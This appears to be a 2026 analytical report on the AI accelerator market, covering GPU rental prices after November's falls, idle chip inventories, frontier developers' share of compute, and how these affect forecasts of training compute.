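Musk confirmed that small deployments had become cheaper to rent but denied that rental prices were falling overall. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that he put the boundary between small and large deployments at roughly 5,000 GPUs. He said that some closely connected clusters were becoming significantly more expensive and that SpaceX's average rental price was rising. Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but prices for small deployments can fall while prices for large clusters rise. A startup that needs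 500 GPUs can choose among many small providers, but few sites can connect tens of thousands of GPUs well enough to train one model.

On 30 November, The Information reported unsold servers, falling rents and "a sudden overhang of supply". 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) relays its report that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of the cloud company Featherless AI, described a smaller drop, having signed three- to five-year contracts for B200s and B300s at 20% below the average October rent. Michael Burry, who had compared Nvidia with Cisco, said that if the report was right, the decline had only just begun.

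Unlike an unrented server, an unsold one adds nothing to rental capacity until someone installs it in a powered data center. It puts downward pressure on hardware prices first, and may never affect rents if its buyer keeps it in a warehouse. At least some of the servers for sale in late November were the B300s displaced by the American remote-access rule.

Short-term rents also fell, but some had begun to recover by the end of the month.

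| Chip | Ornn's recent peak | Ornn, 23–24 November | Change from peak | EconoTimes, change in week to 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | about $14.30, mid-October | $10.87 | −24% | −5.7% |
| H200 | about $7.80, 11 November | $6.53 | −16% | +14.7% |
| B200 | about $9.95, 8 November | $9.07 | −8.8% | +4.7% |
| H100 | – | – | – | +2.1% |

The B300 was the only one of the four whose rental price was still falling. By 28 November it cost just 14% more than the B200, though it has 50% more memory. EconoTimes suggests, as a possible explanation, that customers expected more B300s to arrive and that B200s were harder to find. One week is too short to show a trend, particularly on an index in which the H200's price can rise almost 15% in seven days.

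Cloud companies such as Amazon had said their capacity was sold out, mostly before the November price cuts. These statements describe what customers have reserved, which can be more than they use, so a company can be sold out while its customers compete with it to rent out the same servers. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that, according to brokers, some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet servers they had rented.

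Tenants had also done this in the spring, when they could profit from a severe shortage. SemiAnalysis compared it then to subletting an apartment during the Monaco Grand Prix. By December, at least some seem to have been trying to cut their costs.

### Anthropic's 50,000 H200s

Accounts of the SemiAnalysis note differ on whether Anthropic had decided to give up a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX资讯 describes a decision, while IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026) reports only that Anthropic might not renew the lease. SpaceX was already offering the chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current market rent.

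The cluster is a small part of what Anthropic rents from SpaceX. IT之家 reports that Anthropic would pay $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX had delivered everything in the contract. At $5 an hour each, the cluster's 50,000 H200 GPUs would cost about $180 million a month. Anthropic may be paying more, since its first agreement with SpaceX, in May, works out at roughly $7.80 per GPU per hour ($1.25 billion a month for most of a site with more than 220,000 GPUs). At that rate the cluster would cost about $285 million a month. It would therefore account for 6% to 9% of the $3.1 billion, which is more than double the monthly payment in the May agreement.

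Colossus 1 in Memphis, the site in the May agreement, also had technical problems. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of communication delays and mismatched chips. It seems likely that the H200s are part of that site. If so, Anthropic may simply be replacing awkward older machines with better ones.

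The effect would be much larger if Anthropic left SpaceX entirely. Anthropic's executives told analysts in November that the agreement would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, but a few days later he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably rent much more. From early 2027, the contract allows cancellation with 90 days' notice. At hourly rents of $7.80 to $11.46 per GPU, $3.1 billion a month pays for 370,000 to 545,000 GPUs, around ten times as many as in the H200 cluster.

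If Anthropic stopped using SpaceX's GPUs, it would have to run its work on other chips. If it moved to new chips that nobody else had reserved, SpaceX's GPUs would become spare capacity. If it rented chips that other companies would otherwise have used, those companies could move to SpaceX, and the market would have no more idle chips than before.

### Did scarce credit cause the high rents?

One explanation for the high rents of 2026 is that money was scarce as well as chips. On this view, lenders cut the share of chip costs they would finance from 80% to 50%. Neoclouds then bought fewer chips, which left fewer to rent and pushed rents up. If that is right, high rents make demand for computing look stronger than it is, and they should fall when lenders finance a larger share of chip costs.

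*Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*, a post on a GPU lender's blog, reports that lenders tightened their financial tests and contract terms after several borrowers had to restructure their debts. It adds that operators with a record of keeping their machines busy got the best terms, so the share that lenders would finance probably varied widely. In October, Hoffman (2026) reported in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that lenders were growing noticeably more fearful.

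If lenders cut the share of a chip purchase they would finance from 80% to 50%, the effect would be severe for a company with little money of its own. With $1 billion, it could previously borrow $4 billion and buy $5 billion worth of chips. After the cut, it could borrow only $1 billion and buy $2 billion worth, a drop of 60%.

But the chips that neoclouds couldn't afford were still sold. Nvidia's revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and its stock of finished goods shrank in the first half of 2026. Tighter credit therefore seems to have changed who owned the chips more than how many went into use. This change in ownership could still raise short-term rents if the new owners kept the chips for themselves, but they would then have less reason to rent from neoclouds.

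The direct effect of more expensive financing on rents is also small. If loans cost 10% a year and shareholders want a 25% return, the average financing cost is 13% with 80% debt and 17.5% with 50% debt. A $69,000 B300 ties up about half its price on average over its life, so the extra 4.5 percentage points add about $1,550 a year, or 22 cents an hour over 7,000 paid hours. Rents were several dollars an hour above cost. Scarce credit could explain the rest of that gap only if it greatly reduced the number of chips for rent.

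The main problem with this explanation is timing. One-year H100 rents rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, but SemiAnalysis dates the shift from a shortage of chips to a shortage of finance to the middle of 2026. Lenders grew more nervous in October, yet rents fell in November, when they should have risen if the explanation were right. Chips ordered before lenders tightened could plausibly still have been arriving, but the early rise in rents would still need another cause.

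Tight credit also affects the customers that rent the chips, many of which depend on investors' money. 财联社 lists higher financing costs among the reasons for weaker demand in November. Scarce credit can therefore lower rents by reducing demand or raise them by limiting new capacity. It may have kept neoclouds from adding capacity in the second half of 2026, but it did not start the rise in rents, which could not have stayed far above cost without customers willing to pay them.

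### Was November the start of a general surplus?

A pessimist could argue that supply has overtaken demand, because rents fell across the market and the remote-access rule and one departing tenant were too small to cause this. Alternatively, the rule may have released a batch of chips at once, in which case rents would settle once customers absorbed them.

Prices fell broadly only for long contracts. On Ornn's index, the B200 was still 40% more expensive in early December than three months before, and hardly cheaper than on 24 November. Ornn's head of markets called the November fall a one-time drop connected to the rule, Сизов reports. The head of research at Silicon Data, another index company, had seen no evidence of an effect on demand. Both assessments would be unlikely if many machines had been idle.

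The size of the rule's effect is harder to judge. The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that perhaps one gigawatt of computing would return to the market, which he considered a lot but not enough for an extreme glut. By SemiAnalysis' figures, a gigawatt runs about 480,000 of the latest Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. If the world had about 38 million H100 equivalents running in October, this would be 3% of them. At the growth rate assumed earlier, it equals about eight days of worldwide chip sales.

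However, most running accelerators are not for rent at short notice. If only a tenth were, an extra gigawatt would expand the short-term market by almost a third, easily enough to push rents down sharply. The pessimist's claim that the rule was too small is therefore weak for short-term rents. Much of the effect may also still be to come, because the licence deadline for existing data centres is in February 2027.

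The timing of the price decline is a better argument for the pessimistic view. The B300's rental price peaked in mid-October, a month before the US government released the rule, although Nvidia was already restricting such rentals by early November and some owners may have acted early. Anthropic's H200s cannot have added capacity in November, because new tenants won't get them until 2027. Something else must have started the decline, most likely the growing number of B300s in service.

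Multi-year rents are the strongest evidence for the pessimist's view. In an invented example, customers in October expect a GPU to rent for $9 an hour in the first year, $7 in the second and $5 in the third, so a three-year contract costs the average, $7 an hour. By late November, the first-year rent has fallen by 9%, to $8.20, and the three-year rate by 35%, to $4.55. The expected rents for the second and third years must then have fallen by more than half, from a combined $12 to about $5.45. A drop that large suggests that customers have become much less worried about finding capacity in 2028.

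They had some grounds for this. 东方财富网's *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis thought the United States could have a surplus if chips released by the rule coincided with larger supplies of Google's and Amazon's own accelerators in 2027. In June, JPMorgan had forecast that AI chip shipments would rise 43%, from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. But that forecast was five months old by November and showed slower growth than the 61% it gave for 2026, so it can't by itself explain why long contracts suddenly became cheaper that month.

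Some signs of weaker demand had also appeared. 中财网 cites data showing slower growth in the use of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure and bill their models' work. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) notes that token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions during 2026. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose by 48% from late August while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%. A developer facing both changes would need 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour to cover the same share of its rent. Better software can provide some of that increase, but developers that fall short will rent less or demand lower rents.

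These figures are consistent with a market that was still short of working chips in early December but expected to have plenty within a year or two. The release of chips under the trade rule can't account for all of the November falls, but the falls don't establish a general surplus. The picture should be clearer in early 2027, when SpaceX has to find customers for the H200s and the licence deadline passes. If the H200s rent quickly at $5 and on-demand machines remain hard to get, the surplus was local and brief. Another price cut by SpaceX while other providers have idle GPUs would mean the surplus was general, as the pessimists argued.

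## How much of the chip stock reaches frontier training

At the end of 2025, five frontier developers were using about 6 million of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold. The final training runs of the models they released probably used less than 1 million. The size of the largest training run therefore depends less on the total stock than on who controls the chips, what else those owners need them for, and whether enough of the chips can work together.

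| End of 2025 | H100 equivalents | Share of all sold |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 100% |
| Running | 12–16 million | 60–80% |
| In use by five frontier developers | 6.1 million | 31% |
| Their research and training | 3.1–3.7 million | 15–18% |
| Their final training runs | 0.3–0.8 million | 1.5–4% |

The last two rows are rough calculations. They assume that all five developers gave 50% to 60% of their computing power to research and training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They also assume that final training runs used 10% to 23% of that share, the range found at three AI companies.

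### The frontier developers' share

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 20% to 30% of the total running. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for five developers, including the AI labs inside Google and Meta. The table's figures are in millions of H100 equivalents, and each range should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

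| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Total | 1.46 | 6.13 | – |

The total for the five is 38% of running chips if 16 million were running and 51% if only 12 million were. Epoch AI is therefore probably right that the five used less than half, but this is not certain. A longer installation delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, because those start from the chips each company owns and exclude the ones it has yet to install.

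The five developers' computing power grew about 4.2-fold in 2025 while the total sold worldwide tripled, so their share of all chips sold rose from about 22% to 31%. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 18% of running capacity, assuming the shorter delay. If both quadruple their capacity in 2026 while the world's triples again, their combined share will reach 24% by the end of the year.

Most of the chips that frontier developers don't use are running other work. Meta uses them to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and cloud companies rent them to thousands of other customers, some of whom run freely available models or work on images, biology or robots. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little, so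 to grow they usually have to outbid someone else or wait for new chips.

### Where the estimates come from

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years. It reported electrical power of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert this into chips. An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. A GPU in a GB200 rack draws about 2.09 kilowatts but counts as 2.5 H100s. With 1.9 gigawatts, OpenAI could run 1.3 million H100s, or GB200s equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added chips each year in about the mix that Nvidia was selling, which gives 1.74 million H100 equivalents.

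The main uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts cover only the computing equipment or also cooling and other building systems. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they cover only the equipment. If they also cover building systems, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100 equivalents.

OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Dividing its estimated rate of spending at the end of the year by the hourly price of an H100 equivalent gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the estimate from power. The estimates for 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

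The estimate that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100 equivalents depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do about 23% less computing per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The known sites fit the estimate. Amazon's Indiana campus, which it built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100 equivalents, and a Mississippi site with another 200,000 probably serves Anthropic too. Anthropic's spending fits less well, since it reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on computing in 2025 but supposedly had 74% as much power. It may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip.

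The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab involve more guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total. It assumes Meta's lab gets about half of the company's running chips, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

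SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because SpaceX has disclosed how many GPUs its two Memphis sites hold. Epoch AI's documentation puts the lab's total at 635,000 instead of 615,000, apparently on the assumption that some of a second batch of GPUs were running by December.

All these figures count the chips a developer could use, including idle ones. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them could raise the figure by up to about 25%. Anthropic's figure includes such chips because Anthropic pays for them.

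### Research, training and serving users

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power, or about 870,000 H100 equivalents, for research and development, which includes training. It used the rest to serve users. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI cites, so training and research made up 60% of the total.

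Anthropic kept spending most of its computing budget on research in the first half of 2026, even as customer demand grew very quickly. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's computing bill for those six months was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving customers. A developer in that position could in principle serve more users by doing less research, or the reverse, so a chip shortage doesn't have to reduce training first.

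Google's split is harder to establish. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of Google's computing power. That would be about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, well above OpenAI's research capacity. But if half of Google's chips serve the cloud business, only 10% would remain for search, advertising, YouTube and the consumer version of Gemini, which seems too little.

The line between research and serving users has also become less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so much of the work is the same as answering users. Researchers also use models directly, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Chips that are good only for running models can therefore contribute more to research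 than they used to.

Most research computing never goes into a released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

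These are shares of spending, and final runs account for a larger share of the calculations because they keep chips busier than experiments do. Three companies are also a small sample, and OpenAI's share may have changed since 2024. If it stayed at 9.6% in 2025, OpenAI used an average of about 84,000 H100 equivalents for final runs. Companies don't do final runs all year, so OpenAI could have done the same amount of computing with about 250,000 chips over four months.

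A single training run may not use a whole cluster, even one built for training. Meta announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its frontier models in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for the never-released Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

### The arithmetic of one training run

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

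operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so 100,000 H100 equivalents running for 100 days at 35% utilisation perform

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations.

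That is about 16 times the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3 model. It takes 240 million chip-hours, which would cost about $560 million at the March 2026 rate for one-year H100 rentals.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Operations |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 of the 100 days lost to faults | 5.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 16-bit arithmetic throughout, at half the speed | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
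| 15% utilisation | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 250,000 H100 equivalents | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

A utilisation of 35% is at the top of the 15% to 35% range that Denain and Wu assume for the main phase of training. They chose that range because they were studying the H800, which has slower links. They assume lower figures for reinforcement learning. Many training runs also use 16-bit arithmetic for at least some of the work, because 8-bit numbers are less precise.

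The example also assumes that all the chips can work on one model and that none has to serve users during those 100 days. It treats every H100 equivalent as an actual H100.

### Why spare chips may not help

A developer that finds 100,000 spare H100 equivalents may still be unable to do the run in the example, because training requires more than peak speed.

A model has to fit in the combined memory of the chips training it. With a common training method, each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) takes about 16 bytes, including the extra figures needed to update it. A trillion-parameter model therefore takes about 16 terabytes, which fills 200 H100s (80 gigabytes each) or 56 B300s (288 gigabytes each), before counting the data passing through the model. Spreading a model over more chips creates more traffic between them, so a stock of older chips with little memory loses more of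 its peak speed.

Chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly. In the usual method, groups of chips work on different portions of the data, then combine the changes they have calculated for the model before starting the next step. If each change takes two bytes, a trillion-parameter model produces 2 terabytes of changes per step. Two sites joined by a 1-terabit-per-second line would need 16 seconds to swap them. If the computing took 20 seconds, the chips would spend 44% of their time waiting. On a line ten times faster, they would wait 7% of the time.

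Engineers can reduce the wait by sending results while the chips are still computing, or by combining results less often. Google used several data centres to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, so one run doesn't have to stay in one building. But Google had planned its sites and network for this, and a developer renting from ten unrelated cloud companies would have no such network. SpaceX reportedly struggled to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites even though it owned them all.

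Mixing chip generations also leaves chips waiting. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the faster ones finish early and sit idle until the slowest are done. A cluster that divided its work equally between H100s and B200s would waste most of the B200s' extra speed. The developer can give older chips less work, but only by adapting its software.

Chips from different makers are even harder to combine. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Amazon, Google and AMD, and has written software that assigns each job to suitable chips. The software took "years of significant investment to build", according to the company's prospectus (quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini, 2026). Assigning whole jobs this way is much easier than spreading one training run across all four makers' chips.

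Older chips also need more electricity for the same peak speed. According to Epoch AI, 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts, while enough GB200s to match their peak speed need 83.

Finally, the developer has to keep the chips long enough. The 90 days' notice in Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX is ten days shorter than the training run in the example. Developers save copies of the model as they train, so an interrupted run isn't lost, but they would need another suitable cluster to finish it. Spot capacity is much less useful because the provider can take it back at short notice.

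Spare chips can still help indirectly. If a developer uses 40,000 chips in a large cluster to serve customers, it can serve them from 40,000 scattered rented GPUs instead and use the whole cluster for training. It can also move small experiments off the cluster. About nine-tenths of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, so chips that are unsuitable for those runs could still free up many that are suitable. But the rented chips have to be running already, so those waiting in warehouses for power don't help.

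### How developers responded to the shortage

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic called the market for computing "intensely competitive" and warned that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could "prioritize their own compute needs" because they also sell their own AI. A prospectus has to list everything that might go wrong, so such warnings are weak evidence on their own, but Anthropic's spending shows that it was short of capacity.

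According to Anthropic's later filing, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $5.0 billion of the computing the company received in the third quarter of 2026 was under short-term contracts, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic says this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the previous quarter.

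The filing doesn't give the premium Anthropic paid for short contracts. If its long contracts cost between a quarter and half as much as its short ones, in line with market prices that autumn, the same capacity would have cost $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion under long contracts. Few companies would pay that premium unless they needed the capacity immediately for customers or research.

Anthropic has reserved far more for later years. According to Forlini, it has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to computing and infrastructure. It also plans to rely less on the large cloud companies through a scheme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases capacity from partners that find the land and power and run the data centres. Payments under these five-year leases come to $125.2 billion, excluding interest.

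Reserved chips may never arrive. According to the amended filing, Anthropic's commitments of every kind total about $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion is for deals that one side can end or that depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance or a building. Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due by September 2027, so these deals could do little to ease the immediate shortage.

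OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 26 gigawatts in contracts that OpenAI had disclosed by July, almost 14 times the power it had in use at the end of 2025. The contracts include 10 gigawatts of a chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom and 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators. Its own chip could make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but Broadcom had not yet shipped it in large numbers.

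Developers can also ration their products. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 to its highest-paying subscribers first in February 2025 because, Sam Altman said, it had run out of GPUs. That August, Anthropic introduced weekly limits on its coding tool after some customers had run it around the clock. Limits take effect at once and cost nothing to implement, but they send customers to competitors. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts in 2026 suggest that it would rather pay more than turn away too much business.

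### Who gains when chips are scarce

Owners of running chips gain most, especially if they have not rented them out for years at a low price. SpaceX is the clearest case. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this amount nearly matches Anthropic's spending on short-term capacity, though neither company states the connection in its filing.

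The deal also changed which frontier models the chips were used for. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100 equivalents, almost a quarter of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million left by mid-2026, out of SpaceX's 1.4 million. SpaceX competes with Anthropic in AI but could apparently earn more by renting out those chips than by using them itself.

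Large cloud companies benefit from renting out chips, but some are short of chips themselves. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and still agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more computing power than OpenAI rented, yet it had signed contracts to rent more from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius. A company that both owns chips and trains models can at least choose which of its projects to delay.

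Tenants who signed long contracts before rents rose also benefit, provided their supplier delivers, but they may depend heavily on that supplier. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to accounts described by Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Smaller developers pay more and have less choice, but they can still get some chips despite the scarcity. The startup Reflection AI rents GPUs from SpaceX for $150 million a month, enough for about 18,000 GPUs at the price Google pays. MiniMax and Z.ai released models after spending $141 million and $216 million, respectively, on research computing in about a year, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024.

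A company behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because it can learn from what the leaders have already tried. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. If followers do need fewer experiments, a smaller developer should put a larger share of its research budget into final training runs. MiniMax did, but its share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded, and Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. The figures are therefore weak evidence that small developers can make up for a lack of chips by copying.

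The evidence on academics is even thinner. Air Street Press projected that mentions of AI chips in open research papers would rise by 10.7% in 2026. Mentions of the H100 and H200 more than doubled, but the A100 was still mentioned more often, and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, appeared two-thirds as often as the H100 and H200 together. Researchers are evidently still working, often on older or cheaper hardware. But many of these papers come from companies, and the count leaves out projects that never started for lack of chips.

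Higher rents reduce what a university can do with a fixed grant. Renting 64 H100s for a month cost about $79,000 at the one-year rate of October 2025 and $110,000 five months later, assuming a provider had that many available.

Public supercomputers offer another route to frontier-scale training. Germany's JUPITER has 23,536 GH200s, Nvidia chips with the same peak speed as the H100. Under the same assumptions as before, one team using the whole machine for 100 days could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, almost four times as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. But JUPITER has to serve many research groups, and a project with 1% of the machine would get 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. In the United States, Argonne National Laboratory is installing two systems with a total of 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, about as many as Colossus 2 had at the end of 2025. Academics' access to frontier-scale training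 will depend partly on whether such laboratories are willing to give one project most of a machine for months.

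## How inventories affect forecasts of training compute

Idle chips shift a forecast of training compute by a few months at most. An error in the growth rate of chip sales soon matters more because it compounds. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, but by late 2026 the rate looked closer to 2.5-fold. Over two years, capacity would grow almost 11-fold at the higher rate and about 6-fold at the lower one.

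### From chip sales to a training run

Few companies publish how many accelerators they sell, so forecasters usually start with revenue. Epoch AI divided Nvidia's revenue from each chip generation by an estimated price and arrived at sales of 4.3 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 2.5 million Blackwells up to October 2025. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, put the figures at 4 million and 3 million, excluding China. Epoch AI's estimates were therefore about 8% above his figure for Hopper and 15% below it for Blackwell.

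A forecast of the largest training run then takes four more steps:

1. Convert the chips to H100 equivalents and add them up.
2. Subtract the chips that are not yet running.
3. Estimate how much of the rest each frontier developer controls.
4. Estimate how much of that goes into one training run, for how long and at what utilisation.

These quantities are multiplied together, so a 20% error in any one of them changes the result by 20%. Chip makers' inventories and parts orders affect how many chips they can sell over the next few quarters. Idle chips matter in the second step because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts accelerators once they are ready to install, whether or not they are running.

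If the delay between a chip's sale and its use stays the same, running capacity grows at the same rate as the total sold, but later. If the delay changes, the two rates differ. Suppose the total sold grows 2.5-fold in a year while the average delay falls from six months to three. Running capacity then grows 3.1-fold, because 15 months' worth of sold chips come into use in 12 months. A forecaster who took that for a new trend would overestimate growth in the following year.

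The delay is hard to measure from electricity use because estimates of the power that chips need vary too much. If data centres drew less than the chips sold would need, the difference would show how many were idle. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counted more than 15 million H100 equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts before the power for servers, networks and cooling. To include that power, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 in one analysis but says elsewhere that the true ratio is roughly 2. The resulting totals are 25 and 20 gigawatts, and the difference between them is about as large as the idle share that a forecaster would be trying to measure.

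### How fast chips and training runs are growing

Epoch AI calculated the 3.3-fold rate, a doubling every seven months, by fitting a trend to the computing power sold each quarter from 2022 to 2025. The 90% range was 2.7- to 4.1-fold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that new computing power sold per quarter had grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The earlier fit combined the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed.

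The estimated number of chips depends on the growth rate used. If the total had kept tripling every year, it would have reached 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of October 2026. If quarterly sales grew at the newer rate from the 4 million sold in late 2025, the total was about 42 million in October and will reach 50 million around the end of December. The 8 million difference is as large as the highest estimate of idle chips at the end of 2025.

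Training runs have grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. However, little of the evidence is recent. In May, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest run it knows of is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Extending the trend from that run to December 2026 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A run of that size would need more than 800,000 H100 equivalents for 100 days at 35% utilisation, nearly half of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

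Part of the growth in training compute comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has increased 1.4-fold a year, which leaves about 3.6-fold for other causes, mainly more and faster chips. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If the other causes continued at the same pace, compute for the largest runs would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

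Even 3.6-fold growth is faster than the growth in chip sales, so frontier developers would need a rising share of the world's chips. In May, Epoch AI gave an example in which the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches about 80% within five years, or in three if the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year.

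### What the idle chips are worth

An idle stock is easier to compare with other influences on a forecast when one expresses it in months of growth:

months = doubling time × log₂(running capacity with the idle chips ÷ running capacity without them)

Assuming a three-month installation delay, switching on the 4 million H100 equivalents that were idle at the end of 2025 would have raised running capacity by 25%. That equals about 2.3 months of growth at the older rate, at which capacity doubled every seven months.

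| Idle H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Increase in running capacity | Months, doubling every 7 months | Months, doubling every 9 months | Months of growth in training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 25% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 8 million | 67% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |

These figures are close to the assumed delays of three and six months because the idle chips are those sold during the delay. Switching them all on immediately provides the capacity that would otherwise have been running three or six months later. This gain can happen only once, and afterwards capacity grows no faster than new chips arrive.

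The last column shows how long training runs take to grow by the same percentage at a rate of fivefold a year. It assumes the largest run would get its usual share of the extra chips, which is generous because scattered chips are hard to combine.

The best-documented stocks are much smaller. The 500,000 to 660,000 H100 equivalents that Amazon may have had in warehouses in October 2026 equal about a week of growth in the world's AI computing power. Nvidia's finished goods in July would have lasted 26 days at its pace of sales. Since Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, those goods equaled about two weeks of growth, and less without the graphics cards and network switches.

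### Why revenue is a poor measure of computing power

A billion dollars buys very different amounts of computing power depending on the chip. This table uses the average prices and speeds in Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | Price | H100 equivalents per chip | H100 equivalents per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | 12,500 |
| H100 | $25,000 | 1 | 40,000 |
| B200 | $37,000 | 2.5 | 68,000 |
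| B300 | $43,000 | 2.5 | 59,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.3 | 199,000 |

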